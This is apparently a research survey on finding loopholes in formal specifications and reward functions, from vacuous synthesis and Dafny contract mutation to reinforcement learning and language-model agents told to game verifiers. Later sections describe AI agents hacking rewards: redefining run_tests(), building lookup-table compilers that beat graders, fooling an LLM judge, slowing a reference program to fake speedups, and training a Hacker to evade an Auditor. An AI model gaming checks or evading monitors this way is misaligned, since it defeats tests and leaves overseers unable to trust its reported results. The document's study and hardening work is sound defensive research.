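Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019), in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, describe two systems that satisfy the specification of an arbiter that must never give two grants at once and must eventually grant every request. One waits for requests and grants process 1 first if both processes request at the same time. The other alternates between the two grants forever, whether or not there are any requests. The alternating arbiter has two states, which is the minimum, because an arbiter without memory would keep favoring the same process whenever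 both kept requesting. A synthesizer that tries small systems first may well return the alternating arbiter.

If a specification is too strong for any system to satisfy, the synthesizer reports failure and may supply a counterexample. If it is too weak, as Kress-Gazit and Torfah point out, the tool returns a system without reporting how it filled the gaps. They suggest tightening the arbiter's formula by replacing the implication with an equivalence, G(r₁ ↔ F g₁). This excludes the alternating arbiter, but it also excludes every other arbiter, so a synthesizer would report failure. Suppose process 1 makes no request at step 0 and makes one at step 1. The request requires a later grant, so F g₁ is already true at step 0, where r₁ is false, and the equivalence fails.

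The alternating arbiter satisfies its specification vacuously, since it also satisfies the stronger G F g₁, in which the request plays no part. An engineer can exclude it by demanding at least one run on which G F g₁ fails, meaning that the grants to process 1 eventually stop. LTL applies to each run separately, so it cannot require that such a run exist. Non-vacuous synthesis therefore adds quantifiers over runs:

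A φ ∧ E ¬φ[ψ₁ ← ⊥] ∧ E ¬φ[ψ₂ ← ⊥] ∧ …

Here A means "on every run", E means "on some run", and φ[ψ ← ⊥] is the strengthened φ from the replacement test for vacuity. A solver can look for such a system as follows.

1. The engineer fixes the number of states, N. The transitions and outputs are unknowns for the solver to fill in.
2. The tool translates ¬φ into an automaton, which accepts a run if the run keeps returning to certain accepting states. The accepted runs are the ones that violate φ.
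3. The solver must number every reachable pair of system state and automaton state so that the numbers never fall along a transition and always rise on leaving an accepting state. A loop through an accepting state would need numbers that rise forever, so a valid numbering exists only if no run violates φ.
4. For each E condition, the solver marks a path through the automaton for that condition. The numbers on this path must fall at every step until it reaches an accepting state, where they can start again. They can't fall forever, so the path must keep returning to accepting states, and the required run exists.
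5. If the solver finds no solution, the engineer increases N.

Requiring only one suitable run still allows the arbiter to give pointless grants on most other inputs. The engineer can then ask for a system on which the strengthened formula fails for all the same input sequences and at least one more, and repeat this until no such system with N states exists.

But a less vacuous system is not always better. The specification G r → F g requires a grant if the request stays on forever. A system that waits ten steps before granting will never grant if the request stops within those ten steps. It therefore has more runs without a grant than a system that waits nine steps, and it counts as less vacuous. A system that waits eleven steps is less vacuous still, and this continues without limit, so the search favors ever slower arbiters.

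The degenerate system is the useful result for someone testing a draft, because it exposes the weakness in φ. Non-vacuous synthesis helps afterward by making the synthesizer return a system that doesn't rely on the same trick. But it doesn't repair φ, so the next tool to use the formula may still find the loophole.

### Three tests of a sorting contract

In *IronSpec*, Goldweber, Yu and colleagues developed three ways to test contracts in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks code against its contract. Their example is the sorting contract that requires only ascending order, so an empty list satisfies it, as does [1, 42, 100] for the input [1, 6, 7, 2]. The missing clause, multiset(input) = multiset(output), requires each number to appear as often in the output as in the input. Writing input = output instead would make the contract too strong, because only a list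 that is already sorted could satisfy it.

The least demanding test is an automatic sanity check, which takes about 300 lines of code and never runs the verifier. It raises a high-severity flag if no postcondition depends on the input, or if none constrains the output. It raises milder flags if the postconditions cover only part of the input or output. The sorting contract gets a high-severity flag because its postcondition never mentions the input. But the check is easy to satisfy. Requiring the output to be as long as the input would remove that flag, and a program could still meet the contract by returning a list of zeros of the right length.

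A specification-testing proof is like a unit test for the contract instead of the code. The tester chooses an input and an output and claims that the contract accepts or rejects the pair. For example, the tester claims that the sorting contract rejects the output [42, 500] for the input [42, 1, 500]. Dafny can't prove this, but that may only mean it needs more hints, so the tester reverses the claim. Dafny then proves that the contract accepts the pair, which confirms the loophole. A tester can also check that the contract accepts good outputs, so this method detects contracts that are too strong as well as too weak. Goldweber and colleagues wrote 70 of these proofs for five small specifications, and only 21 needed extra hints, but the tester still has to think of the bad output.

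The remaining method needs a program that already has a proof. IronSpec makes mutants of the specification, which are copies with one small change, such as < in place of ≤. It discards any mutant that is no stricter than the original, since the program will always satisfy it, and any that has become trivially true. It then reruns the whole proof against each remaining mutant. If the proof passes, the program satisfies a stricter specification than the original, and the tester examines the behaviors that the original allows and the mutant forbids.

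This hint can be indirect. A sorting program that always returns the empty list also satisfies the contract with < in place of ≤. The only outputs that the original contract allows and this mutant rules out are sorted lists with repeated numbers, which are good outputs. The surviving mutant is useful only because it leads the tester to ask why the program never produces such a list.

Goldweber and colleagues applied these methods to six real verified systems and found ten specification bugs, all confirmed by the systems' authors.

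| Source of the first hint | System | Bugs | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanity check | TrueSat, a logic solver | 2 | A constructor could ignore its input; another method's output was only partly constrained |
| Sanity check | Specification of Ethereum 2.0 | 1 | Some fields of an output could take any value |
| Sanity check | AWS Encryption SDK | 2 | Encryption and decryption could return a zero byte whatever the input |
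| Specification-testing proofs | QBFT, a blockchain consensus protocol | 3 | The model of dishonest nodes was too restrictive in one way and too permissive in another; a function that creates blocks was underspecified |
| Specification mutation | Distributed Validator protocol for Ethereum | 1 | The model was too vague about what dishonest nodes could attest |
| Specification mutation | daisy-nfsd, a file server | 1 | The server could return an error every time |

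The code behind the five bugs from the sanity check appeared to be correct. To confirm the loopholes the tool had flagged, the researchers themselves wrote bad implementations to exploit them and showed that the proofs still passed.

In QBFT, the bugs had masked one another. The model prevented dishonest nodes from forwarding certain signatures they had received, but let them send signatures that appeared to come from honest nodes. When the researchers removed the restriction on forwarding, the safety proof failed, and they constructed a case in which the protocol violated its safety property.

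Mutation also contributed to that discovery. Mutants that restricted the dishonest nodes even further kept surviving. Goldweber and colleagues count these as false alarms, because limiting an adversary can't endanger a system, but the survivors led them to ask whether the adversary was already too limited. Across all the specifications they tested, 61 mutants survived, and 13 of them were false alarms.

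### Mutating the program

Testers have long graded test suites by the share of mutated programs that the tests catch. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) applies this method to contracts. It mutates the program, leaves the contract unchanged and checks whether Dafny still accepts the result.

In their main example, a method should return the numbers that two arrays have in common. Its contract requires every returned number to be in both arrays, but it doesn't require the method to return all the numbers they share. A mutant without the block that adds numbers to the result always returns the empty list, and it still verifies.

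MutDafny has 40 mutation operators, each of which makes one type of edit, such as deleting a statement or swapping one variable for another. Thirty come from mutation tools for other languages, and the other ten come from bug fixes the researchers found among 1,475 changes to Dafny projects. The tool produced 118,458 mutants from 794 programs, and 30,459 survived. Even the 11,035 survivors in methods with postconditions were too many to inspect, so the researchers chose 24 files at random and examined the 284 survivors in them by hand, which took one person eight hours.

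| Result of the inspection | Surviving mutants |
|---|---|
| Behaved exactly like the original program | 157 |
| Pointed to a weak specification | 77 |
| Inconclusive | 50 |

Together, the 77 useful mutants revealed five weak specifications. One was for a method that inserts a value into a search tree, and it never required the value to be in the tree afterward. Language models had written the programs with the other four, and researchers had already noticed three of those weaknesses. The sample shows that mutation finds real omissions, but it provides little evidence of how common they are in carefully reviewed industrial code.

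The 157 are called equivalent mutants. *Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems* (Ji, 2023) gives an example from a payment system. The code sets a balance to 0 if the amount withdrawn is greater than or equal to the balance, and otherwise subtracts the amount. Changing "greater than or equal to" to "greater than" makes no difference, because subtracting an amount equal to the balance also gives 0. No contract could reject this mutant without also rejecting the original program. Since no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike, people will always have to review some of these false alarms.

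Other false alarms occur because the specification's author deliberately left some implementation choices open. A sorting contract should accept both quicksort and merge sort, so a change from one to the other should survive.

An engineer can run a surviving mutant of a program to see whether it is a loophole, but a surviving mutant of a specification identifies a whole set of behaviors, and someone still has to find a bad one among them. However, specification mutants can expose flaws in the description of things that have no code. For example, the dishonest nodes in the Distributed Validator protocol exist only in the specification, so no change to the program would have exposed the vague description of them. A solver can also compare the strictness of two specifications, which lets IronSpec discard many useless mutants automatically.

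Neither method is well suited to finding specifications that are too strong. If a postcondition wrongly excludes good behavior that the program happens to avoid, the proof still passes, and mutating the program only produces more programs to test against the same postcondition. IronSpec can find preconditions that are too strong by reversing its filter and looking for weaker preconditions under which the proof still passes.

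### Fuzzing for blind spots

A fuzzer generates many random inputs for a program and keeps modifying the ones that lead to something new. Ji built a tool called FAST that fuzzes the program itself. Its inputs are modified copies of the program, and it looks for copies that still satisfy the original specification.

FAST tries every place where it can make an edit in a small codebase, and uses an evolutionary search for a larger one. It verifies each mutant and checks the error messages. It then further edits mutants that remove errors or produce new kinds of error, even if they still fail verification, favoring those with few remaining errors and few changes.

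FAST uses the project's test suite to help determine whether a gap in the specification is deliberate. If a mutant passes verification but fails a test, the specification probably omits something the tests check. If it passes both and the tests run the changed code, the gap is probably deliberate. If no test runs that code, a person has to decide. The method depends on the tests and the specification having different gaps, which is more likely when different people write them.

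Ji first applied FAST to the Diem Payment Network, whose core consists of about 2,000 lines of smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). FAST found 404 places to edit and reported 16 surviving mutants. Thirteen revealed omissions in the specification, which the developers fixed. For example, the program is supposed to add 1 to an account's sequence number after each transaction, which stops attackers from replaying old transactions. One mutant added 0 instead and still passed verification, though a unit test caught it. Of the three harmless survivors, one was the equivalent mutant described above and two changed behavior that the specification deliberately left open.

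The other target was s2n, Amazon's implementation of the TLS encryption protocol, which had 6,772 places to edit. In 72 hours, FAST found 348 surviving mutants. Ji examined 22 and counted 21 as blind spots. The proportion may be lower among the rest, because Ji gave priority to mutants that failed tests. One mutant reversed a check for a missing pointer, so the program would crash if it reached the next line. The mutant passed both verification and testing because neither covered the value involved.

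Evolution also found mutants that single edits would have missed. In a function that clears a block of memory, one edit made the function always return a failure, whatever the result of a validity check, and this mutant failed verification. A further edit swapped the two branches, so the function always continued as if the block were valid, and this version passed. But only nine of the 348 survivors combined edits in different places, and combinations of up to three edits revealed nothing new in Diem.

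### Assertions that no run reaches

Vacuity checks find another kind of error in verification code that is already in use. In *Verifying Verified Code*, Priya, Zhou and colleagues (2021) studied a C library at Amazon Web Services whose developers continuously ran 169 proofs. Each proof sets up some data, calls a function and asserts what should be true. The researchers adapted all the proofs to SeaHorn, another verification tool, and used it to check, for each assertion, whether any run could reach it.

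In a proof about swapping items in a priority queue, some assertions were inside a conditional that mistakenly used "and" instead of "or". No run could reach them, so the verifier had nothing to check and reported no error. The mistake had been present for at least two years. A coverage report showed that the call containing the assertions was never executed, but apparently nobody noticed.

The researchers found another error indirectly. They had assumed that requests for memory always succeed, which made some assertions vacuous. When they dropped this assumption, a proof failed, revealing that the definition of a valid byte buffer used the buffer's length instead of its capacity. Their report led Amazon to review its proofs of this type, which uncovered many other problems.

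The check for unreachable assertions doesn't catch a reachable assertion that tests the wrong thing. One proof about multiplication checked for addition overflow instead of multiplication overflow. It passed because, to save time, its author had restricted one factor to 0 or the largest 64-bit number. Priya and colleagues found the mistake when they removed the restriction. The reachability check also produces noise, since compilers duplicate some assertions and delete others as dead code. The researchers found no new bugs in the library itself, and they say they don't know which specification errors remain.

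### Limits of these searches

Both kinds of mutation and Ji's fuzzer start from a finished program that satisfies φ, so they suit verified software better than a draft objective for a robot that has no controller yet. Synthesizers, IronSpec's sanity check and specification-testing proofs need only the specification.

Starting from a working program also keeps the search close to the intended solution. Small edits to a cleaning robot's controller might make it skip a corner or scrub too late, but they are unlikely to make it cover its lens. If neither the program nor the specification deals with some requirement, there is no corresponding code or clause to mutate.

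The sorting contract shows how small edits to a specification can fail to reveal a missing requirement. When Goldweber and colleagues paired the weak contract with a correct sorting program, IronSpec generated 50 mutants and none survived. They attribute this to the program's loop invariants, statements about each pass through a loop that help the verifier complete its proof. But changing a single operator in "the output is in ascending order" could not have added the missing requirement that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

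Loop invariants can also cause program mutation to miss loopholes. They describe the original code, so an edit may make an invariant false even though the edited program still satisfies the contract. The proof then fails and the tool discards the mutant. Ji notes that someone would have to update the invariants by hand to find the loophole.

Finally, the number of possible changes grows much faster than anyone can verify them. Even with only one possible edit at each of n places, there are 2ⁿ combinations. The tests for s2n finish in seconds, but verification takes tens of minutes. IronSpec needed 162 minutes on a cluster of 21 servers to process 197 single-change mutants of one part of QBFT. Ji's fuzzer found new survivors more and more slowly until the total leveled off, which may mean only that it had found the ones its edits could easily reach. Bounded synthesis has a similar limit, because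 a loophole that needs N + 1 states won't appear in a search for systems with N.

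## Training reinforcement learners on a draft reward

A reinforcement learner can start without a solution and try any action the environment allows, whereas mutation needs a working program. Reinforcement learners tend to exploit badly written rewards, so an engineer can search for loopholes in a draft specification by rewarding a learner for satisfying it.

Nathan Lambert suggested a related use of this tendency in Interconnects' *Using RL's exploitation to debug*. Many robotics and self-driving companies already run their controllers in detailed simulators, and Lambert proposes training a reinforcement learner there to make the controller fail. For a robot that moves objects from a pile to a conveyor belt, the learner would choose the objects and the belt's speed, and its reward would be the negative of the robot's. It might find objects that the robot grips too weakly and drops. Lambert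 expects some of the failures to be dull, such as shapes the robot can't pick up, and thinks it will take some creativity to decide what objects the learner can choose from.

Lambert calls this adversarial verification, but it is falsification rather than a gaming search. Lambert's adversary would put dirt where the cleaning robot tends to miss it. In a gaming search, the adversary would control the robot itself and might cover the lens.

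### Training past apparent success

The engineer first compiles φ into a reward, for example as a reward machine, and picks a measure of the intended result that the reward does not use, such as the simulator's record of whether the floor ends up clean. The engineer then trains several learners from different random seeds and saves copies of each policy, called checkpoints, at regular intervals.

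In the two-step example, a robot that scrubs at both steps satisfies φ in 99 percent of episodes and leaves a clean floor just as often. Most people would stop training there. With more training, the learner may eventually switch to covering the lens and waiting, which satisfies φ every time. This can take a while, because a robot that scrubs through 100 episodes has a 37 percent chance of never failing, and those episodes then provide no evidence that any other behavior earns more reward. If the learner does switch, its average reward rises from 0.99 to 1, which is hard to see on a graph, while the share of clean floors falls from 0.99 to 0. The engineer can then compare the checkpoints on either side of the drop to see what changed.

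Many specifications have no such record to compare with, so the engineer must find suspicious runs in other ways. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of language-model agents in 147 environments and audited their behavior every one to three days. They reconstructed the submissions from the three best sessions in each environment and looked for large groups of sessions with identical scores. In one task, where agents had to write an interpreter for WebAssembly programs, 53 of 225 sessions scored exactly 28.74. An interpreter that prints "error" for every input gets that score, which is 75 percent of the best honest result. The audits contributed to 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories, and many types of flaw were first discovered through the agents' behavior rather than through code review.

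Some of these flaws would have shown up without any training. Zarov and colleagues recommend checking that constant, empty and do-nothing policies score about zero. In a task to build a graphics driver, 93 percent of the visible tests of one function expected it to report failure, so a driver scored well if that function always reported failure. The three best submissions scored 0.71 to 0.76, with about 80 percent of the score coming from this trick, while the best honest driver scored 0.37.

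Other exploits are too elaborate for such a list. One agent, asked to write a C compiler, ran an existing compiler on the public test programs and stored the results in a table. The grader renamed variables and changed the spacing to detect such tables, but the agent had indexed its table by a form of each program that was unaffected by either change. The table matched all 518 altered programs, and the agent scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest compiler.

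### Why a run may find nothing

A learner can reinforce a loophole only after stumbling on it. Many recent projects train language models with a method called GRPO, which samples a group of attempts at the same task and gives attempt i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r_i is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely. If every attempt gets the same reward, there is nothing to learn from the group. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, gives the probability of avoiding this when K independent attempts each succeed with probability p:

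1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt has probability p of finding a certain loophole, eight attempts will find it at least once with probability 99 percent when p is 0.5, but only 0.8 percent when p is 0.001. With 100 attempts, the probability is 63 percent when p is 0.01 and about 10 percent when p is 0.001. Rare loopholes are therefore easy to miss. A learner that never satisfies φ, like some of Bacchiani's, hasn't searched among the satisfying behaviors at all.

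Engineers often add intermediate rewards, a practice known as shaping, to help the learner get that far. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a model that had to write Dafny programs together with their proofs. With a reward of 1 for a verified program and 0 otherwise, the trained model solved 71.0 percent of held-out tasks. It solved 93.5 percent when the reward also counted how many of the necessary facts each attempt had proved. On an easier task that required only the proof, the results were closer, at 75.2 and 76.7 percent.

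Shaping can create loopholes of its own, and Ma and colleagues guard against an obvious one by fixing the number of facts to be proved before the attempt begins. For each kind of fact c, the partial score is

r_c = max(0, N_c − e_c) / N_c,

where N_c is the number the task requires and e_c is the number of failures. An attempt that fails one fact out of four scores 0.75. If N_c instead counted the facts in the model's own program, the model could add six statements that are trivially true and raise its score to 9/10.

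Their scoring also ranks an honest partial proof above a program that verifies only because it changed the specification. A program that tells the verifier to assume what it should prove scores lower than no submission at all. A gaming search needs similar rules, because a learner that edits φ reveals nothing about the weaknesses of φ. The engineer should also check each behavior found in a shaped run against φ alone, since a behavior that only collects intermediate rewards is not a loophole in φ.

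It makes sense to vary the reward scheme and the algorithm as well as the seed. Bacchiani's sparse and shaped rewards led learners to different solutions of the same formula. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025) studied five algorithms in 15 environments and found that reward density and how well the reward matched the true objective significantly affected how often agents hacked the reward.

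Exploration matters for the same reason. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models to write specifications for Dafny programs and tested two common additions to the reward. An entropy bonus rewards the policy for varied choices, and a KL penalty lowers the reward as the policy drifts from the starting model. The choice of additions made little difference to the quality of a single sample. Over many samples, the models with an entropy bonus found good specifications for more programs, while those without it did no better than the starting model did with 16 samples. But the bonus made training unstable, and runs collapsed after roughly 100 steps, which is another reason to save checkpoints.

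An experiment with a planted loophole shows how much the training budget can matter. Researchers trained Qwen 3 4B, a small language model, on programming problems for 200 steps. The grader called a function, run_tests(), that the model's code could redefine. The prompt mentioned the function but not that it could be redefined. Before training, the model tried to redefine it in 0.09 percent of its answers, so someone who read 100 answers would have had about a 9 percent chance of seeing an attempt.

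The model discovered the loophole after 80 to 100 steps. By the end, 79 percent of its answers to the evaluation problems passed only because the model had replaced the tests. In another 14 percent, it replaced the tests even though its solution was correct. A control model trained without the loophole did neither. If the researchers had stopped at step 50, the grader would have looked sound. When they added imperfect detectors to the training, the results also depended on the seed. Most runs ended with either no hacking or a hacking rate of 40 to 60 percent, so a single run could have given either impression.

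Training can also turn up shortcuts that a separate search has missed. For this reason, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) had agents try to hack each environment before training began, then kept auditing the learner during training. It gave runs with confirmed hacks a reward of zero, and the share of such runs stayed below 2 percent.

### Weak contracts in a Dafny dataset

Tan's main training run exposed weak contracts, although it was not designed to find them. In each task, a model with 7 billion parameters received a programming problem in English and a Dafny contract, and had to write the code. A program earned a reward of 1 if it compiled and verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. Programs that altered the contract or used certain commands to bypass the verifier also got 0. On 265 held-out tasks, the average reward rose from 0.022 before training to 0.581 at step 430.

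To find out where the gains came from, Tan read the model's answers to five held-out tasks at successive checkpoints. The answers had become short and hardly changed between checkpoints. One contract required only that the result not be negative, so the model returned 0. Another defined the right answer with a helper function that computed the remaining area of a farm as ab − a − b + 1, and the model just called that function.

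Returning 0 is wrong for anyone who wants the problem solved, but the farm program gives the right answer for every input. Whether it is a loophole depends on what the contract was for. It would satisfy a farmer, but not someone trying to teach a model to devise algorithms.

Tan also found that the partial credit for compiling drew the model toward standard templates that compiled without verifying. Even a reward of 0.1 can have a large effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one attempt in a group of eight compiles and none verifies, that attempt gets an advantage of about 2.65, the same as if it had been the only one to verify and the others had earned nothing. Repairing the contracts would not remove this flaw, because it is in the reward shaping.

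The average reward did not reveal any of this. The initial 0.022 could mean that 2.2 percent of the programs verified, or that 22 percent compiled and none verified. The held-out tasks were not an independent measure either, because they were scored with contracts from the same collection. By step 500, the training reward had risen from 0.595 to 0.752, while the held-out reward had slipped to 0.539. Tan interprets this divergence as overfitting. It is little evidence about gaming, since returning 0 works just as well on a held-out task with a weak contract.

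Tan's stricter definition of success has the same limitation. It excludes programs that change the contract or bypass the verifier, but a program that returns 0 does neither. Running the programs on ordinary tests would have been a better check.

Tan then had a language model rate a larger collection of 2,334 tasks for difficulty, faithfulness to the English description and leakage of the answer, and kept 1,149 of them. Reward in a new run on these tasks peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The drop from the earlier run doesn't measure how much of that run's reward came from weak contracts, because the filter also removed easy tasks and the new collection drew on more sources. The five logged tasks show how the model gamed its contracts, but they are too few to show how often it did so.

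### Models that write the specification

In *Re:Form*, the model received a program and wrote its specification, which makes gaming easier. Yan and colleagues at first rewarded a specification if it compiled and Dafny could prove that the program satisfied it. Weaker specifications are easier to prove, so the models learned to write very weak ones. Some of their postconditions stated that "abc" equals "abc", or joined a real condition to *true* with an "or".

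Other weak specifications looked more plausible. One was for a program that searches a grid for a princess, marked with the letter p, and returns her position. The reference specification requires the returned cell to contain a p, but the trained model's specification requires only that both coordinates be between −1 and n − 1.

As training continued, the share of specifications that verified rose, but the share at least as strong as the reference fell. The reward did not use the references, so they could serve as an independent measure.

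The researchers responded by adding what they call a subset reward. The model earns it if Dafny can prove two implications, where *ref* marks the reference specification and *gen* the generated one:

- pre_ref → pre_gen
- pre_ref → (post_gen → post_ref)

The first implication means the new specification covers at least the inputs that the reference covers. The second means the new postcondition guarantees at least as much on those inputs. For example, the sorting contract that requires only ascending order fails the second test against a reference that includes the missing clause. The ordinary verification check is still needed alongside the implications, because the impossible postcondition *false* implies everything. With the new reward, slightly fewer specifications passed verification, but their quality improved substantially.

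Even the improved specifications may have gaps. For the princess program, a model trained with the subset reward wrote two postconditions: if both coordinates are −1, no cell contains a p, and if neither is −1, the returned cell contains one. Yan and colleagues present this as strictly stronger than the reference because it also covers grids without a princess. But as printed, a position such as (−1, 5) satisfies both postconditions vacuously, and the reference rules it out.

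The subset reward also requires a reference specification for every program, here written by another language model, and it accepts a weak specification whenever the reference is equally weak. A later project, *SpecRL* (2026), instead prepares a set of outcomes that the program cannot produce and rewards a verified specification according to the share of them that it rejects. This resembles the specification-testing proofs in IronSpec, except that the tests are prepared in advance and used as a reward.

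### Exploits in the verifier

Training can also expose weaknesses in the program that checks the result, even when the specification is sound. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of assistant tasks on a simulated phone. Its verifier compares the agent's actions with a reference list, requiring exact matches for details such as message IDs and using a language model to judge free text.

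When the researchers used this verifier as a reward, a learner learned to fool the judge on search tasks. The agent's final message is the only action to check in these tasks, so the reward depends almost entirely on the judge. In one example, the agent had to name the contact with whom the user had the most events. Its message introduced the result but gave a block of template code in place of the name. As training continued, the code in such messages became more complex, and the judge accepted wrong answers. Adding a general check on the message's style stopped the exploit.

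The published verifier agrees with human labels on 98 percent of 450 sample runs. This figure reflects ordinary behavior and gives little assurance against a learner, which will concentrate on the remaining 2 percent if reward is easiest to get there.

### Adversarial Reward Auditing

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train a learner specifically to exploit a reward while avoiding detection. Their target is a learned reward model, a neural network that predicts which answers people would prefer, rather than a formal φ. They keep this network frozen and train two others. The Hacker writes answers, and the Auditor estimates the probability that an answer is genuine rather than exploitative. The Hacker maximizes the average of

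R(x, y) + λ log A(h) − β D_KL(H ‖ π₀).

R(x, y) is the proxy reward, the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. Training on it alone would reinforce any high-scoring answer, honest or not.

A(h) is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that an answer is genuine, based on the reward model's activations h as it scores the answer. Because of the logarithm, the Hacker's penalty rises steeply as the estimate falls, from about 0.1λ at 0.9 to 2.3λ at 0.1.

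The last term is a KL penalty for moving the Hacker's distribution of answers, H, away from that of the starting model, π₀. Without it, the Hacker could drift into gibberish that scored well. The constants λ and β set the weight of each penalty.

The Hacker learns little if the Auditor improves too quickly, and the Auditor misses new exploits if it improves too slowly. After a warm-up period, Beigi and colleagues therefore update the Auditor only when the Hacker has been evading it. They also store older exploits that were hard for the Auditor to detect, so that it doesn't forget them.

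The researchers tested the trained Auditor on 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all high-scoring. The reward model gave the two groups nearly the same average, 0.91 and 0.89, while the Auditor gave them 0.89 and 0.21. In a second stage, they used the Auditor to reduce the reward for suspicious answers during ordinary training. For Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered the rate of gaming on coding tasks from 57 to 18 percent, and the model solved slightly more of the tasks.

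Their training curves also suggest how to schedule checkpoints. When models learned to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, proxy reward and true performance rose together for a long time before diverging, so a short run would have missed the problem. When models learned to write longer answers, true performance peaked early and then declined. On coding tasks, it collapsed soon after the model learned to exploit the tests, and widely spaced checkpoints could miss when this happened.

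A search against a formal φ could use the same objective with some changes, such as replacing R with the reward compiled from φ. A learned model may give a strange answer a high score only because of a prediction error, whereas a behavior that satisfies φ does so however strange it looks.

The Auditor needs a bigger change, because a formula has no internal activations to read. It would have to work from the agent's actions or from observations that φ doesn't use. An engineer could train it on loopholes from earlier runs, which would push the learner toward new ones. If the Auditor were trained on many examples of covered lenses, the cleaning robot might start laying cloth over the dirt instead. But as the learner gets better at evading the Auditor, the Auditor becomes less useful for identifying the new loopholes, so some other judge has to examine them.

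The KL penalty is the easiest term to transfer and perhaps the least useful. If the starting policy is a competent cleaner, a strong penalty keeps the learner close to that behavior and away from the distant loopholes that justify using reinforcement learning. Tan's runs on Dafny contracts used no KL penalty.

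## Language models instructed to pass the check without doing the task

A language model can read φ, work out what it omits and propose a loophole before anyone runs the robot, whereas a reinforcement learner has to find the loophole by trial and error. For example, an engineer might give a model the cleaning rule G(dirt_seen → F clean), the definition of *dirt_seen* and a list of the robot's actions. The model can infer that the rule holds if *dirt_seen* is never true, look for an action that ensures this, and suggest covering the lens. The engineer can then check the suggestion with a short simulation.

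Nearly all the evidence about these gamers comes from coding benchmarks, sets of tasks used to compare models. In these benchmarks, φ is usually a test program, and the gamer is an agent that can run commands and edit files.

### Instructions, attempts and memory

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) give their gamer the original task but instruct it to exploit the verifier instead of solving the task. They also tell it that a legitimate solution doesn't count. The gamer gets up to three attempts. After each failure, a language model summarizes what the gamer tried and how the verifier responded, and the gamer can read this summary before trying again. The researchers also tell the gamer that a small variation on a failed idea may be enough. If all three attempts fail, they treat the task as robust against that gamer. Their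 full method alternates these attacks with repairs to the verifier.

Models told to pass the check without doing the task sometimes do the task anyway. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) released 6,289 attack runs by three models on command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 passed the verifier in 2,146 runs, but 1,027 of those were honest solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed in 1,533 runs, of which only 38 were honest. Counting every pass as a loophole would therefore greatly overstate what Opus found. The number of hacks alone may still understate what it could have found if it had followed the instruction every time.

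A model told to cheat may return the correct answer and present it as an exploit. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 for wrong patches that would pass the tests of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Over three runs, 28 of the 91 passing patches were the reference fix. Rajan suggests that when a fix is small, the shortest patch that passes is the fix, though the model may have memorized some of these fixes.

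When Rajan showed the gamer the first 30 lines of the reference fix and told it not to submit that fix, only 6 of 141 passing patches matched the reference. The share of tasks with a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference rose from 32.0 to 57.8 percent. Showing the gamer the intended fix seems to help it find different ones that pass. Some of these patches may be valid alternatives. The evidence of a loophole is stronger on the 21.8 percent of tasks where the difference appeared on an input described in the bug report.

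### Letting the gamer read the verifier

A blind gamer has access to the task and its working environment but not the verifier's source code. A verifier-aware gamer can read that code but not edit it.

In KernelBench, only gamers with access to the verifier found one of the exploits. The benchmark's tasks ask for faster programs for graphics processors, and the score is the reference program's running time divided by the submitted program's. One of Zhong's verifier-aware gamers raised this ratio by slowing the reference program, and the verifier reported a speedup of 93,862 times. Verifier-aware gamers used this exploit twice, while none of 49 blind attempts on the same task did. Zhong and colleagues point out that a blind gamer could in principle have found it by thinking about the formula. The 49 failures are weak evidence of safety because, even if the attempts were independent, they rule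 out only success rates above about 6 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Each model had three attempts per task. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the gamer passed the verifier without doing the task.

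| Gamer | Blind: attack success rate | Blind: tasks hacked at least once | Verifier-aware: attack success rate | Verifier-aware: tasks hacked at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% | 68.6% | 82.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% | 87.3% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 37.3% | 83.3% | 95.1% |

These rates are weak evidence of how common loopholes are, because the researchers had chosen tasks that a weaker model could both solve and hack. Comparing the columns is more informative. Gemini was by far the least successful at gaming the check without access to the verifier, but with access it did about as well as Sol.

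The table also shows that allowing more attempts has limited benefit. If every blind attempt by Opus had the same independent 69.9 percent chance of success, three attempts would succeed at least once on 1 − 0.301³, or 97 percent, of tasks. The actual figure was 87 percent. A given gamer fails repeatedly on some tasks, so giving it more information may help more than allowing another identical attempt.

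Blind searches can make a weak verifier appear sound. For 53 KernelBench tasks, Zeng's team moved the verifier into a separate environment and isolated the timing measurement from the submitted code. After these changes, Sol's success rate in blind attacks fell from 85.5 percent to zero, but it still succeeded in 96.9 percent of attempts when it could read the verifier.

Whether these exploits matter depends on which agent will face the specification. Zhong's team told its verifier-aware gamer to ignore exploits that nobody would plausibly discover without the source, since an agent in training or evaluation normally doesn't see the source. Zeng and colleagues dropped that restriction and required only that the exploit work a second time. Zeng's rule suits a draft specification better, because a learner that receives thousands of rewards from a verifier can gradually discover weaknesses that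 a blind model would have to guess in a few attempts.

### BenchJack

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, which tries to game a whole benchmark at once. It takes a coding agent (Claude Code in the paper) through three stages.

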